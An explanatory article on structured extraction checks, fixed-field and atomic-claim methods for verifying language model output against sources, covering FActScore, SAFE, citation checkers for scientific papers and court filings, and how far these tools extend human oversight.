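# Structured extraction checks on language model claims, and how far they extend human oversight

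## What is a structured extraction check, and what is it meant to do for human oversight?

A structured extraction check tests a language model's writing by turning the text into small, defined units and comparing each one with a source. A program does this, often a second language model. Some checks fill in a fixed form with entries such as a year, a degree or a place. Others rewrite the text as atomic claims, which are short sentences that state one fact each. Either way, the reader gets a verdict on each unit instead of having to judge the text as a whole. AI safety researchers are interested in these checks because they might let one person supervise much more machine writing than they could read carefully.

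### Too much to read

Scalable oversight is the general problem of finding methods that let people supervise AI output that is too large in volume or too difficult to judge unaided. Most of the research concerns difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes techniques that less capable systems could use to oversee more capable ones.

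Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes. They are mainly concerned with code, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, but prose is also slow to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recruited 475 people to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, using the web. Participants judged about 25 sentences an hour each. At that pace, one person would need a full working day to check a 200-sentence report.

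Someone still needs to spend that day because models still state falsehoods. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions that models must answer without search or other tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% in November 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. If a model got 60 questions in 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 false answers, not 59.

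Models differ a great deal here. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 11%. That works out to roughly five false answers per hundred questions, which is still a problem for a reader who cannot tell which answers are false.

A model with search should do better than this on plain facts, but models still make errors when they have the source. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) gave models the abstracts of eight scientific papers and asked for a summary that answered a question. They estimated that the average GPT-4 summary contained 0.84 claims that the abstracts did not support, and the average Claude 2 summary 1.55. Those models are long out of date, so the kinds of error are more instructive than the counts. Some summaries slightly exaggerated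 a finding, presented a study's aim as its result, or attributed a claim to two abstracts when only one supported it. Such sentences look just like the correct ones around them, and George and Stuhlmüller admit that they would probably have missed many of them without a model's critique.

### From a text to a list of verdicts

The running example is a fictional chemist, Mara Lind. A model writes that she took her PhD in chemistry at Uppsala in 1998 and moved to Toronto in 2001. According to the source, she received a licentiate (a lower degree) in 1998 and a PhD in 1999, both from Uppsala. Toronto does not appear in the source.

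The check runs in five steps. First, the program extracts the units: a PhD, from Uppsala, in 1998, and a move to Toronto in 2001. Next, it finds a source, unless the model has already cited one. It then compares each unit with that source, and should find that the year of the PhD conflicts and that the move has no backing. It combines the verdicts into a judgment on the whole text. Last, it sends the doubtful cases to a person, who can look into those two points without rereading the whole biography. The fourth and fifth steps get less discussion than the others, though they determine how much work is left for the person.

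For combining verdicts, George and Stuhlmüller used the simplest rule available. A language model estimates the probability that each claim is correct given the sources, and the probability that the whole summary is correct is the product of these:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$$

The product shrinks quickly as claims are added. If a summary makes twenty claims and each has a 98% chance of being correct, the summary has about a 67% chance of containing no error. George and Stuhlmüller assumed for simplicity that the claims are independent, but claims often aren't. If a model has confused Mara Lind with another chemist of the same name, her degree, her university and her move will all be wrong.

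The system that Jain and colleagues built shows how the last step can work. Their model splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and then rates both the claims and the sentence. It does all this 50 times for the same sentence. The most common rating becomes the verdict, and the share of usable runs that agree with it becomes the measure of confidence. Where confidence was 62% or lower, people did the rating. That cut-off, which the researchers picked because accuracy was about at its highest there, sent 280 of 1,918 sentences to human raters. At 25 sentences an hour, one pass over those 280 takes about 11 hours, against 76 for the full set. (Probably a little more than 11, if the sentences that puzzle the model are also slow work for people.)

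This gain in volume makes the checks attractive, but it depends on the other 1,638 verdicts, which no person looks at. The checker is itself a language model and makes errors. Bowman and colleagues expected that scalable oversight would very likely consist of extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models, which is what these checks attempt to do.

### Truth, support and attribution

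A structured check tests whether a source supports a claim, and whether the source that the model cited supports it. It does not test whether the claim is true, though people often confuse these three questions.

A source supports a claim if, read fairly, it establishes the claim. Since sources can be wrong, a claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported. Suppose the source on Lind contains a misprint and she did take her PhD in 1998. The model's sentence about her degree is then true, but a check that marks it as unsupported is still correct.

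Attribution means linking a claim to the source that is supposed to support it, and it can be bad even when the claim is true. Lind may really have moved to Toronto in 2001, and a staff directory there may confirm it. But if the model cites the Uppsala source for the whole sentence, the attribution is bad because that source doesn't support the claim about the move.

The designers of a check choose what it tests, and their choice affects what counts as an error. George and Stuhlmüller call a claim hallucinated if the source material given to the model does not support it, even if another source would. In their example, the source describes how a government carried out a transport policy, and the summary adds that the policy was meant to address sustainability. The addition may well be true, but it counts as a hallucination unless the source gives sustainability as the goal. This strict definition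 gives the checker a definite text to compare claims against, but it also flags some true statements.

The opposite failure, a false claim with plenty of support, is more worrying for oversight. Soren Dunn, a summer research fellow at the University of Chicago, tried to design a procedure that would let people verify simple claims very reliably. *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models* describes a series of increasingly strict rules, each of which Dunn then tried to fool. The strictest required several reputable sources from the model and another that the evaluator had found independently. It still let through the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition, the paranormal foreknowledge of events, exists. The sources that Dunn counted as directly or indirectly supporting the claim included an encyclopedia entry, a news article and two books by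 academics. Dunn both wrote the trick claims and judged them, and was generous about what counted as support, so the test doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it does show that requiring more sources doesn't solve the problem when the sources share the same bias.

A more everyday weakness of attribution is that few readers follow it up. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* blames the small citation links in chatbot answers, which are a nuisance to open. It proposes that models answer with exact quotations from primary sources, that a lightweight program confirm each quotation word for word, and that anything the model has inferred carry a separate label. One commenter objected that this works only where the fact is already stated explicitly somewhere, not where the user wants explanation or synthesis. The post's author agreed, and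 conceded that synthesis is most of what people want from language models, but suggested having the model write its synthesis first and then check every claim in it against the sources, which amounts to a structured extraction check.

### Many small checks for one hard judgment

The idea behind current structured extraction checks is older than the checks themselves. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for people to train a system on tasks too large for any person to judge, by dividing the tasks. In their scheme, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, passes these to copies of the model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict what the person and the copies produced together, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. For questions about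 a document too long for the person to read, such as a hundred-page design, they hoped to keep splitting until each question depended only on isolated facts in small parts of the text.

An extraction check does nearly the same with a biography or a report. The important difference is that in most extraction checks a program chooses the subquestions and draws the overall conclusion from the answers from the start, and the person sees only the result. In iterated amplification the person does both, at least until a model has learned to imitate those choices.

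Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence in 2018 was thin. They trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written algorithm, instead of a person, to split the problems up. The models learned almost as fast as they would have from the correct answers. In the researchers' view, this gave no evidence on whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. They added that solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Dunn points out that debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, rests on the same assumption, called the factored cognition hypothesis, that hard problems break down into easy ones.

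George and Stuhlmüller's factored verification was an early application of this approach to hallucinations. Both worked at Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises scientific papers. Their method splits a summary into claims, checks each against the sources and, if some fail, gives the objections back to a model for a revision. *Factored Verification*, Elicit's short post about the work, expresses the hope that a single claim is easier than a whole summary for a model to correct and for a person to check. If so, weak models could supervise stronger ones, and oversight could grow along with the systems under it. This is quite convincing for a sentence like the one about Lind's PhD, because anyone with the source open can check the year in seconds without knowing any chemistry.

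An answer can be wrong or misleading even when each of its parts passes a check. "PhD", "Uppsala" and "1998" all occur in the source on Lind, so a crude check that looked for them one at a time would pass all three, even though the answer pairs the degree with the wrong year. A better design can catch that by checking the degree and year together, but some connections are harder to write down as a single item. One of the errors George and Stuhlmüller found in their summaries was the suggestion that two independent findings were connected. A biography of Lind could likewise place a true sentence about a quarrel in her department next to a true sentence about her departure, leading readers to infer that the quarrel made her leave, which no source supports. Dunn divided the evaluation of an answer into whether its claims are accurate, useful and misleading, but left the last out of the study,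 arguing that it depends heavily on human psychology and deserves its own research project.

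## How is a claim checked against fixed fields?

A fixed-field check puts related values, such as "PhD" and "1998", in one record so that a program can check them together. A record is a set of filled fields that describe one event or fact, like a row in a spreadsheet. Someone decides beforehand which fields exist and what kind of value goes into each. This makes comparing the record with a source nearly mechanical, but it also determines which errors the check can find.

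### From a sentence to a record

The schema is the fixed list of fields and their types. For academic degrees, a designer might choose person, degree, institution and year, where the year must be a four-digit number and the degree must come from a list. The check ignores any part of a claim that has no field. The model wrote that Mara Lind took her PhD in chemistry, but this schema has no field for the subject of a degree, so the check won't verify that it was chemistry.

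A program, now usually a language model instructed to answer in the schema's format, then fills the fields from the text. Ordinary software can reject any answer that has a word where a number belongs, but this check doesn't catch a wrong answer in the right format, such as the wrong four-digit year.

Next, the program has to identify the person or thing that the record describes. If two chemists are called Mara Lind, it may compare a correct record with the wrong woman's career. This step can cause most of the failures.

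The program also has to normalise the values, which means rewriting them in a standard form so that trivial differences don't count. "17 January 2012" and "Jan. 17, 2012" become the same year, month and day. "Ph.D." and "Doctor of Philosophy" become the same entry in the list of degrees. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a system that checks the reference lists of scientific papers and limits automatic rewriting to safe cases, such as ignoring capital letters or expanding well-known abbreviations of conference names. This caution seems right, because if a designer had filed the licentiate under "doctorates", normalisation would have hidden the error about Lind.

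Finally the program looks up the source, which may be a document, a database or an official registry, and compares the values. CiteTracer's basic rule is about as simple as a rule can be. For a field $f$, let $v_f$ be the value in the text, $u_f$ the value in the source, and $\nu_f$ the normaliser for that type of field. Then the status of the field is

$$
m_f=\begin{cases}\text{missing} & \text{if } v_f \text{ or } u_f \text{ is empty}\\ \text{match} & \text{if } \nu_f(v_f)=\nu_f(u_f)\\ \text{mismatch} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
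$$

Equality is too strict a test for some types. Places need a containment rule, under which a source that gives Uppsala supports the model's claim that Lind studied in Sweden. The rule works in one direction only, because a source that gives just "Sweden" doesn't establish that Lind studied in Uppsala.

Other fields need a tolerance. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also checks references. It requires a strict match on the title but allows some slack on the venue and year, because a paper often appears as a preprint one year and in a journal the next. The test data from Li and colleagues are stricter and count a reference as wrong even if its year is off by one. Either choice is defensible for papers, but for degrees, a tolerance of one year would accept the mistake in Lind's biography. The right tolerance depends on why correct values differ, and someone who knows the subject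 has to set it.

### Lind's degree as one record

The source on Lind contains two degree records, a licentiate from 1998 and a PhD from 1999. The PhD is the natural one to compare with the model's claim.

| Field | Model's text | Source | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Mara Lind | Mara Lind | same person | match |
| Degree | PhD | PhD | same entry in the list | match |
| Institution | Uppsala | Uppsala | same or contained in | match |
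| Year | 1998 | 1999 | exact | conflict |

If the program picks the licentiate instead, the year matches but the degree conflicts. There is a conflict either way, and a good report would show the reviewer both records because together they suggest that the model probably merged the two degrees.

This works only because the program demands that one source record agree with the claim on every field. CiteTracer has the same requirement, and accepts a reference straight away only if some candidate $e$ in its evidence matches on every field $f$ that the reference contains. A careless program might ask instead whether every field matches some candidate. The difference is just the order of two quantifiers:

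$$
\exists e\,\forall f:\; m_{e,f}=\text{match}\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\forall f\,\exists e:\; m_{e,f}=\text{match}
$$

Lind's record fails the first test but passes the second, which amounts to the crude check that looks for each value separately.

The move to Toronto needs its own record, with fields for person, place and year. Nothing in the source can fill that record, so the result is "not found".

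### Why "not found" is not "false"

If the program finds no mention of Lind moving to Toronto, she may never have moved there, the source may leave the move out, or the program may have searched badly. A checker that reports all three cases as errors will give its user too many false alarms.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had language models write knowledge bases, which are collections of short formal facts such as who wrote which play. They then used a program to check 76 facts that GPT-4.1 had produced about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War against Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The program confirmed only 36. It reported 26 as contradicted and 13 as not found, and it could not handle the relation in the remaining one.

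Most of GPT-4.1's apparent errors were the checker's mistakes. When the researchers reviewed the 26 contradictions by hand, they found that the checker had failed to identify the right entry in 24 of them. For instance, a search for "Hamlet" had returned the 1948 film, so the check on the play's author failed. With those 24 counted as correct, GPT-4.1 got 60 of 62 facts right, or 96.8%. That figure leaves out the 13 facts that Wikidata didn't cover, so it may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. Treating every unconfirmed fact as a hallucination would still have produced 40 alarms, at least 24 of them false.

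Success also varied by type of field. The program confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years, half of the claims about authorship, and none of the nine claims that one person had influenced another, since Wikidata records few such relations. These numbers are only approximate, because the counts by relation add up to 39 confirmed facts out of 67, which doesn't agree with the overall figures. Years are easy to check because, unlike influence, they have one right answer and a standard way to write it.

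### The 2019 origin: scoring summaries by their facts

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues at Google Brain proposed an early version of this kind of check in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (2019). At the time, researchers mostly scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference text. If the reference is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the summary changes only the year, to 1961, five of the six words match. The ROUGE score is therefore 0.83, even though the only fact in the sentence is wrong.

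Their alternative turns both texts into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963), with relations from a fixed list. Let $F_G'$ be the triples from the generated text whose subject and relation also occur in the reference, and $F_T'$ the corresponding triples from the reference. The score is

$$
\text{fact}_{acc}=\frac{|F_T'\cap F_G'|}{|F_G'|}
$$

and the sentence about Pitt gets zero.

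This definition avoids the "not found" problem by leaving out any triple that the reference doesn't cover. That way it doesn't penalize true additions, but a model could also invent a great deal without losing points if the reference doesn't cover those topics. Lind's move to Toronto, for example, would not count against it. Triples also hold little detail. (Lind, educated at, Uppsala) would match even though the year of the degree is wrong, because the triple has no place for the year.

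Goodrich and colleagues combined Wikipedia with Wikidata to train the extractors. If an article about a person mentioned a city, and Wikidata listed that city as the person's birthplace, the article served as an example of text that states a birthplace. Their main model read a text and wrote out all its triples in one pass. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of facts that the model finds, and 1 is perfect. F1 was 0.96 on dates of birth but 0.62 on "educated at", the relation needed for Lind's biography, where only 54% of the extracted facts agreed with the labels.

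The real accuracy was probably higher, because the training labels marked facts as false when they were only missing from Wikidata. Two people reviewed facts that the model had extracted from 30 articles and that counted as errors for this reason. They found that the articles did state 78% of them.

In the first of two tests of the metric, Goodrich and colleagues swapped dates, places and people in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, leaving only about 31% of the facts correct. The ROUGE score for these texts, based on single words, was still 97 out of 100. The main model's score was 65, a clear improvement but still far too high.

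For the second test, four people rated the factual accuracy of 30 machine-written article openings from 1 to 5. They compared each opening with the real one and ignored any claim that the real one neither supported nor refuted. The researchers collected ratings once for articles about actors, where they expected their extractors to do well, and once for articles of all kinds. They then compared each metric's ranking of the texts with the raters' ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

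| Metric | Actors | All kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed relations, best version | 0.668 | 0.453 |
| Fixed relations, main model without filtering | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| ROUGE, best version | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| Triples with free-form relations | 0.258 | 0.128 |

The best version, which first discards sentences that name no person, place or other entity, beat ROUGE by two or three hundredths. With only 30 texts in each set, that difference could easily be due to chance. So the experiment doesn't show that checking facts tracked human judgment better than counting words, at least with the extractors of 2019.

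It does suggest that a fixed schema matters. OpenIE, the free-form method, did far worse than every other method on both sets. It takes the relation from whatever words connect the two names, so "she was born in that town" and "that town is her birthplace" produce triples that don't match.

### When the extractor gets it wrong

Language models can now fill almost any schema from a written instruction, without millions of training examples from Wikidata. This makes fixed-field checks much easier to build, but the extractor can now make things up too.

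In *NewsScope* (2026), Pandya trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to fill in a form for news articles. The form asks for a headline, three key points, the people and organisations involved, a timeline, and two or three checkable claims with evidence from the article. The model's output fitted the form 98.8% of the time. A person also compared a sample of the claims with the articles, setting aside the 15% that were too unclear to judge. The articles supported only 89.4% of the rest, so fitting the form is weak evidence that the contents are right.

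Pandya then added a filter that flags any claim containing a number that isn't in the article. It caught 4 of the 18 errors. The filter wasn't designed to catch overstated findings or causes that the articles didn't support, which the model also produced and which can occur without a wrong number. NewsScope only extracts claims, so someone else still has to check whether the article itself is right.

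A better safeguard is to make the extractor show where it found each value. In *SAFEPASSAGE*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) require the model to copy a passage from the document for every field it fills. Suppose it extracts a hearing date with year 2012, month 01 and day 17, and gives "date of hearing January 17, 2012" as the passage. A program looks for the closest stretch of text in the document, finds "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012", and counts the matching characters. In this case 31 of 35 positions match, for a score of 0.886. The program rejects any passage that scores below 0.6 as a likely invention. A second model then judges whether the passage supports the date.

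The matching has to be loose because language models don't copy text reliably. Even the best ones that Barrow and colleagues tested altered 5 to 10% of the passages, usually by tidying up spelling, capitals or scanning errors. A threshold of 0.6 would also let through a passage in which the model had changed one digit of the year. The second model can still detect the discrepancy, because it compares the extracted date with the document's own wording instead of the copy.

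One model classified a hearing as "private" and cited as evidence the words "date(s) of hearing", which appear in the document but don't indicate whether the hearing was private.

In a test on Canadian refugee decisions, the best version of this check caught 86% of the unsupported fields, and 93% of its flags were right. Its second model was a small one, trained on labels from a larger model and then on 500 human labels, which take about two hours to produce. GPT-4.1 caught 78% in the same role. This is encouraging for oversight because only two hours of human judgment went into a checker that can handle any number of similar documents. However, the test covered only seven types of field in one kind of document, and a new schema might need another two hours of labeling.

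A fixed-field check on a model's writing often needs two extractions, one from the model's text and one from the source. If each extraction is right for 95% of fields and their errors are independent, both are right for about 90% of fields. Using a registry as the source makes the source extraction unnecessary, because a registry already stores its values in fields.

### References in scientific papers

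Reference lists are close to ideal for this kind of check. Authors already write them in something like fields (title, authors, journal, year). Public registries hold the same fields for most published papers, often with a DOI, a permanent identifier that belongs to one publication. Whether a paper exists also doesn't depend on interpretation.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of the available tools, cites an estimate of about 147,000 such references across four large collections of papers in 2025. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), about 79% of non-existent references get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, and 85% of those in a sample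 of biology preprints remained in the published version.

Shi and colleagues' CiteAudit treats a reference as a record of title, authors, identifier, venue and year, and multiplies the results:

$$
S_c=\prod_{k}\mathbb{I}\left(\text{Consistent}(m_k,\hat m_k)\right)
$$

Here $m_k$ is a field of the reference, $\hat m_k$ is the value in the scholarly record, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 otherwise. A single inconsistent field makes the product zero, and the system labels the reference fake. It gives the same label to a reference that it can't find anywhere.

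On references from real manuscripts, the system caught 444 of 467 fakes (95%) but also flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references (about 5%). Fakes made up 14% of this test set, and a quarter of the flags were wrong. In a journal where only 1% of references are fake, the same error rates would produce about 95 correct flags and 510 false ones for every 10,000 references. A person would have to check only about 600 references instead of 10,000, but most of those would be genuine, so a flag alone would not establish fraud.

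The comparison systems did much worse. The commercial checker GPTZero flagged 47% of the genuine references, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was already a few generations old by late 2026, flagged 48%. GPT-5.2 had raised no false alarms on a second test set, whose 3,586 genuine references came straight from clean bibliographic databases. Shi and colleagues regard the results on the two sets as broadly consistent. That is true of their own system, but the difference in GPT-5.2's false alarm rate suggests that results on clean references can be badly misleading. Shi and colleagues also found that chat models don't reliably search for a reference even when told to.

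Li and colleagues address the "not found" problem by giving CiteTracer a third verdict, "potential", for references it can neither confirm nor refute. A reference might get this verdict because it names an author as "Kate" when the registry lists her as Katherine, or because it gives a page number that no public source records. CiteTracer first checks a store of references it has already verified, then any links in the reference and eight scholarly databases, and finally the open web. It stops as soon as it can confirm the reference.

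CiteTracer chose the right verdict for 97.6% of 2,450 references that the researchers had built from real ones, mostly by altering a field. When the researchers replaced its three specialised judging models with a single general one, the F1 score for the third verdict, "potential", fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

Extracting the fields adds errors even in this kind of check. CiteTracer wrongly labelled 3.3% of genuine references as hallucinated when it received them in a structured file, and 6.8% when it read them from a PDF.

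Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had rejected as fabricated. It passed none of them, labelling 929 as hallucinated and 28 as potential. Every reference in that test was fake, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. The references it caught had 2.24 different kinds of error on average, which makes fabricated references easy to detect, since a checker that misses a wrong author can often find a wrong title or year instead. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that in references to real papers, models get the title right most often and the DOI least often.

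However, registries may become less dependable over time. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* warns that once a paper with invented references is published, those references spread into the bibliographic databases that researchers and AI systems rely on. A future checker could then find a database record for a paper that doesn't exist.

### Citations in court filings

American court citations are even more regular. A typical one gives the parties' names, the volume and first page in a published series of decisions, the exact page for the point at issue, the court, and the year. All of these must agree with one another. Cases also have docket numbers, which are the court's own file numbers.

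Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them invented cases. It held about 712 decisions from around the world at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 by November 2026, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. The true number of bad filings must be higher, because the database is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

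Newer models still produce bad citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were bad in the GPT-3.5 era and 1.2% with the GPT-4o of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there were more citations to check and each was harder to check.

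Free tools now do the basic lookup. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit where Hicks works, has software that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener, its database of court opinions, and flags any it can't find. In October 2026, Georgia Tech announced another checker in *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations*. It extracts the citations from a filing and tests whether each is authentic and supports the text. Its developers tried it on 26 real filings with false citations, and it can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement gives no accuracy figure, so it's hard to know how much a lawyer could rely on the checker.

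Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by inserting five kinds of error into excerpts from genuine appeal briefs, adding some model-written case summaries, and having AI agents with access to CourtListener and the web look for the errors. An agent running GPT-5 found every non-existent citation and every case name that didn't match its citation. The researchers created the non-existent citations by naming series of court decisions that don't exist. A fake citation with a real series and a plausible page would be harder to spot, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds.

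The agent found only 53% of wrong page references, largely because many opinions' official page numbers are only in expensive commercial databases. Only 41% of all its flags were correct. For a different agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, 76% of flags were correct, but it found only 63% of the errors, compared with 84% for GPT-5.

Some of the false flags came from treating "not found" as "false". The test contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fabricated, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The stronger agents kept searching when the lookup failed. In one case GPT-5 couldn't find an unpublished decision in the database, so it searched the web and found another court document that quoted the same citation. This kind of searching takes many steps. GPT-5 needed about 15 for an excerpt that typically had two citations,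 and real briefs can have hundreds.

The agent also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, all from before 2022, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. A lookup catches that kind of error, which a tired clerk could easily miss.

### Real cases, wrong points

In a 2025 Pennsylvania filing, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the proposition that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case exists, and the citation gives the correct name, volume, page, court and year, so a registry lookup would pass it on every field. But Liu and colleagues point out that the opinion contains no such rule about identifying a speaker's defamatory words.

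Language models often misstate what real cases decided. Liu and colleagues' test includes 300 statements by older models about the decisions in real cases. A lookup would have confirmed that every case exists, but only 42 of the statements held up when the researchers checked them by hand.

Hicks acknowledges this limit. The Free Law Project's lookup confirms that a case exists and shows the user where to read it, but the only remedy she offers for misstated cases is to read them carefully. AI agents can do some of that reading. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresented holdings and Claude Code found 66%, but they had to open the opinions and interpret them, which leaves room for error. Lookups have the same limit when a model cites a real paper or web page for something that it doesn't establish.

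Adding a "holding" field to the schema would not let this method check what a court decided. A holding is a sentence, often a qualified one, that two lawyers may word quite differently while meaning the same thing. It lacks the type, standard form and obvious rule of comparison that a year has, and no registry has a column for it.

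## How are claims split when no fixed set of fields fits?

A statement about what a court decided doesn't divide naturally into fields, but a program can still check it as a sentence. Claim decomposition splits a text into atomic claims in ordinary words, so nobody has to choose a schema beforehand. Free-form extraction did badly in Goodrich and colleagues' 2019 tests because two phrasings of the same fact failed to match. Newer methods avoid this problem by having a language model judge whether the source supports each claim.

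A language model usually does the splitting too. It decides what counts as a fact, how much of a sentence belongs to each fact, and which words to add so that the claim makes sense on its own. It can get any of these wrong, and different defensible choices also lead to different scores.

### FActScore: counting atomic facts

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later methods follow. It splits text into atomic facts, also called atomic claims, rather than sentences, because a sentence often contains both supported and unsupported facts. In biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time, sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% of sentences contained both kinds.

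Their score is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that the source supports. If a text contains $T$ claims and the source supports $S$ of them, then

$$
P=\frac{S}{T}
$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $P$ over all the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count.

This makes sense only under three assumptions that Min and colleagues state: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these meet the assumptions fairly well.

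FActScore sampled 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of atomic facts for every biography, and paid annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators then compared the facts with the English Wikipedia and marked each supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

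This process cost about $4 per biography, though each was only 110 to 155 words long. Scoring all 6,500 biographies this way would have cost $26,000, so the researchers automated the process with a language model that reads passages from Wikipedia. The automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. That is close enough for ranking models, but less reassuring for someone checking a single text, because facts the program wrongly passes and facts it wrongly fails cancel out in an average.

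Human evaluators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%, though these scores are now out of date. They are not quite accuracy rates, because irrelevant facts counted against a system. PerplexityAI lost more points to irrelevant facts, often copied from search results, than to unsupported ones. Without the irrelevant facts, it would have scored about 85%.

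The automatic scores also depend heavily on the tools. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rescored the original biographies, using open models to split and check the claims. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1% for the same biographies. The ten models compared stayed in the same order as in the main original set-up. So a FActScore can show which of two models is more accurate if the same tools scored both, but a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's facts are false.

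### SAFE: search results and a reward for saying more

FActScore doesn't replace pronouns with names. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it extracts "His notable film credits include The Game". This does little harm when the program is already given the person's name, but a web search for that sentence would be useless.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) takes its evidence from Google Search, so it needs claims that work as search queries. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE has a model extract claims with a prompt taken almost unchanged from FActScore, rewrite them to replace vague references such as "his", and then decide whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

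SAFE also addresses a weakness in factual precision, which is that a model can score 100% by stating one safe fact and stopping. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims and measures recall, the share of that target that the answer reaches:

$$
R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)
$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

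$$
F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}
$$

It is zero if the source supports none of the claims. Suppose three models each write about Mara Lind, and $K$ is 10.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | $P$ | $R_{10}$ | $F_1@10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Long | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The long answer scores higher, even though it contains eight unsupported claims and the short one contains none. That may suit a benchmark of helpfulness, but a person who has to find the errors would much prefer the short answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long outputs and say it is debatable whether longer is better.

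Two papers can also report different $F_1@K$ scores for the same answers if they choose $K$ differently. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims they extracted per answer in each subject area, which ranged from 11 to 32. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs their method with GPT-5, describes $K$ as the median number of supported claims. That number can't be higher than the median for all claims and will usually be lower, which makes full recall easier to reach.

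### VeriScore: only what someone could check

FActScore and SAFE both try to extract every claim in a text. Song and colleagues found claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" in SAFE's output. Its relevance check is meant to remove such claims, but it also removed checkable ones. SAFE was also expensive, with the prompt templates for rewriting and relevance alone costing about $1.70 per 100 claims.

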